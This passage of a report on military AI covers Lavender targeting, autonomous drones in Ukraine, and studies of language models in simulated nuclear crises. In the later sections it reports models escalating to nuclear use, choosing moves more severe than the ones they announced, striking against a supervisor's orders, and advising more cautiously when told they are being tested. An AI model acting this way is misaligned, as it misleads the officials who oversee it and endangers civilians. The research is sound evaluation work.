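Six officers described the same system in detail, which is substantial evidence. But they spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not seen the sample behind the 90% figure or any record of how long the reviews took. If their account is right, AI contributed to wrong identifications, which nobody has shown it did at Minab. People still decided how the army would use Lavender. The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, which the military disputes. Under that rule, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had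 never made a mistake.

### Drones that steer themselves

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence that AI works in combat, though for a much narrower task. A pilot guides an attack drone by video, and jamming usually cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. With newer software, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone tracks it and steers itself the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target could do it with one or two. These are estimates from people who build and use the drones, and nobody ran a trial with similar targets and equal jamming. Still, the benefit is probably real, because the difference is large, the mechanism is easy to understand, and the video soon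 shows whether the drone was on course.

Finding a target is harder for a drone than following one. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connects this with Maven's published accuracy of about 60%. So a drone may reliably follow a truck that a pilot has selected but be quite unreliable at finding one itself.

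Russia is also giving drones more autonomy. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian model, the V2U, that could search for and select targets itself. In July 2026 Russian drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. An investigator can attribute deaths like these to AI only after establishing whether a pilot was still steering just before impact and what the software had locked on to. The wreckage can look the same whether a pilot deliberately chose a civilian car or software mistook it for a military one.

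Autonomous machines can also hurt people without attacking anything. Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, mentions a US Navy test in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Operators lost control of a drone boat for three minutes, and it capsized a tugboat, whose captain had to be rescued. This is apparently the June 2025 accident off California that Reuters described in more detail. The drone suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. Reuters' source blamed a mixture of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the drone's own systems and separate autonomy software. On that account, this was an ordinary engineering accident and the drone didn't misjudge anything it saw. The navy could test for that kind of fault before it endangered anyone.

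### Could AI make war safer for civilians?

Many people in and around the armed forces think AI could help prevent civilian deaths. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew had followed a white car for hours, believing its driver was planning a bombing. They were under great pressure because a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops. The air force's inspector general found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking for one. Software built only to detect children would not have been affected by that pressure or by the crew's belief about the driver.

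Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, proposed tools of this kind in 2022. They would warn a crew that civilians had entered the area, that a building had changed since the last estimate of damage, or that the crew might have lost track of one car and started following another. The tools would not propose targets, so most of their mistakes would cause delays rather than deaths.

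Minab strengthens this argument. Albergotti wrote that AI probably wouldn't have made the mistake, since a close comparison of satellite pictures or even an internet search would have revealed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want target lists checked automatically against public maps. If such a check covered the 1,000 old entries from the earlier example, found 18 of the 20 civilian sites, and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980, analysts would have 67 entries to examine. At half an hour each, ten people could finish in about three and a half hours.

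Better alerts would be an excellent use of the technology, but commanders had warnings before the Minab strike and bypassed them. Better alerts help only if someone has to respond to them before a strike goes ahead.

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. He also recognizes that the comparison is imperfect, because automation increases the number of strikes. People don't usually take three times as many trips because their car drives itself. If AI halves the rate of wrong strikes but commanders carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign might end a war sooner, which the calculation would also have to include.

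A fair comparison of wrong strikes with and without AI would take a lot of strikes. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose people working alone hit the wrong place once in 500 strikes, and people using AI do so once in 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard would require about 23,500 strikes with AI and as many without, far more than were carried out in the whole 38-day campaign against Iran. One terrible strike, or a month without one, therefore can't prove whether AI makes war more dangerous or safer.

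Mistakes that reviewers catch before a strike are more common and so more informative. If 4% of the targets people propose are wrong, compared with 2% of those proposed with AI, about 1,100 proposals of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The Pentagon would have to record rejected targets and the reasons for rejecting them, as well as successful strikes.

Without such records, Maven's supporters can't use the 13,000 strikes to show that the software prevented any civilian deaths, nor can its critics show that Minab would have gone differently without the software. Both can tell a convincing story about any particular strike, and the Pentagon can answer both sides by saying that it doesn't know or that the evidence is secret.

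The Pentagon could make the comparison privately, starting with past strikes. In 2022 it released more than 1,000 civilian-harm assessments to The New York Times. If it still has the video and satellite images from before the strikes they cover, it could mix them with material from strikes that went as planned, run today's software on all of it, and count how many of the civilians the software finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

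## Language models in simulated crises

The Pentagon could rerun past strikes through today's software, but there have been no nuclear wars between two countries on which to test a language model, so researchers use invented crises instead. These experiments are among the few public ways to see how models behave as strategic advisers, a role the Pentagon already has in mind for them. Its Agent Network project covers campaign planning, and Central Command reportedly used Claude to simulate battle scenarios during the war with Iran.

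### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and no conflict. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even from the peaceful start. The models tended to build up their arsenals against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

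*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's actions. The models also couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences.

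Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer ones. Stronger reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely, and the researchers saw nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the most discussed study since then. Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. This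 choice could differ from the announcement. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, such as on cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

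Claude and Gemini mostly wrote about nuclear weapons as tools for getting their way. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, most of its moves went further than it had announced. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne notes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the models expressed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its effects.

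GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most between situations. In games without a deadline, it avoided escalation and lost every time to the other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its typical highest move rose from stationing tactical nuclear weapons near the front to threatening major cities. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models.

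### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules explain some of these results. Each turn, the side that made the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side could therefore only lose territory by making a concession, and civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

A threat to destroy cities also counted for more once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Suppose the opponent is fighting an all-out conventional war, which is worth 100 on Payne's scale. Before any nuclear use, the threat is worth 350, or 250 more than the opponent's action. Afterwards it is worth 850, or 750 more. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw the result of each turn.

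Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation, including one that read, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) called the scenarios extreme and raised the possibility that the companies' top models might have behaved differently. A real leader can also gain from a concession. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that would have counted as a loss under Payne's rules.

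League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results when they let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started a nuclear war only when League and Dawson told the country with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers played each version just a few times and can't say which of their changes to Payne's design mattered. The result is only partly reassuring, because commanders normally give their advisers an objective.

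The models' training data may also explain some of their behavior. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. A model learns from those statements but not from the private meetings where officials express doubts.

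Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between models provide data about models, not about people. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict how a real crisis would go, but a much weaker reason not to use them to test a model that might advise someone during a crisis.

People also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, an American exercise in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. League and Dawson say games strongly bias human players towards action in a way that doesn't match reality. Payne didn't have people play the same 21 games, so his results can't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did.

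### One model, three results

The largest set of answers comes from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

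In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a much starker test, in which nine models advised the only nuclear power in a board game on its last turn. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win at once and that the enemy couldn't retaliate, but didn't mention civilians.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

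| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole crisis | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last turn of a board game | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the difference arises because a small chance of choosing nuclear use each turn adds up over a long game. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance each turn would choose nuclear use at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the difference must come from the scenarios, the instructions and the scoring. There is no single figure for how willing GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike, so an official who has read only one of these studies could be badly misled.

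### Small changes in the question

A model can also change its advice when the facts stay the same. Shrivastava and colleagues found this with older models when they reworded a prompt or ran it again (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024). Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

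The country the models advised also mattered. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, adding at most 8 percentage points.

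Touchent found that language had a large effect. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Explicitly instructing it to do all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to analyse in Japanese, the rate was 37%, and Claude's reasoning often included the moral cost of a launch. American and Japanese officers who consulted the same model about the same crisis in their own languages could therefore get conflicting advice, though five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

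Chupilkin (2026), *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, covers the newest models. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged each of the 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

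The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the chance of success counted for less. The models did not consistently give more weight to civilians.

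If the Pentagon's testers tell a model that they are checking its values, it may give them more cautious advice than it will give a commander, though Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model was being deceptive. A refusal is also weak evidence of caution. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a game.

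Models may therefore behave differently when they treat a crisis as fiction. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their models that the actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated. A current model might treat the scenario as fiction despite being told this, because the countries are named after colours.

### Who writes the list of options

No country is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise strategists and influence their discussions.

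The list of options a leader receives can matter as much as the final choice. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers talked mostly about air strikes, and the naval blockade he eventually chose gained support over the following days. Suppose a model had given him three well-argued options that first morning, all of them air strikes. He would still have made the decision, but he might have made it sooner and without considering a blockade. Automation bias would add to this risk.

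A model can also make an aggressive option look respectable. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play a game about Greenland's sovereignty, and all escalated more when the scenario stressed coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the highest escalation score, but justified its moves in legal and institutional language. An official who read only the justification might not notice how extreme the moves were.

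Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the dangers. For example, a staff that wanted a strike could write the prompt to favor one and present the output as an independent finding.

Models could also broaden the discussion. Panda and Reddie think they could help people work out how an enemy might respond. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, and the models did so in 40 of 136 cases, often to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff could ask an open question 20 times, in several wordings, and show the leader all the different answers. The models' inconsistency would then be useful, though agreement wouldn't prove that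 the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation in that study and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Policy on nuclear command

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. It does not appear to have withdrawn that promise. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment to human control.

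In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government seems to have abandoned this position. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, China said more broadly in its summary of the visit that AI must stay under human control. The United States announced in its own summary a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them.

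Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

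All these commitments still allow AI to do much of the work that leads up to a decision. The researcher Lora Saalman sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy. To address the risks of AI advice, the definition would also have to cover who drew up the options and whether the president knew that a model had helped.
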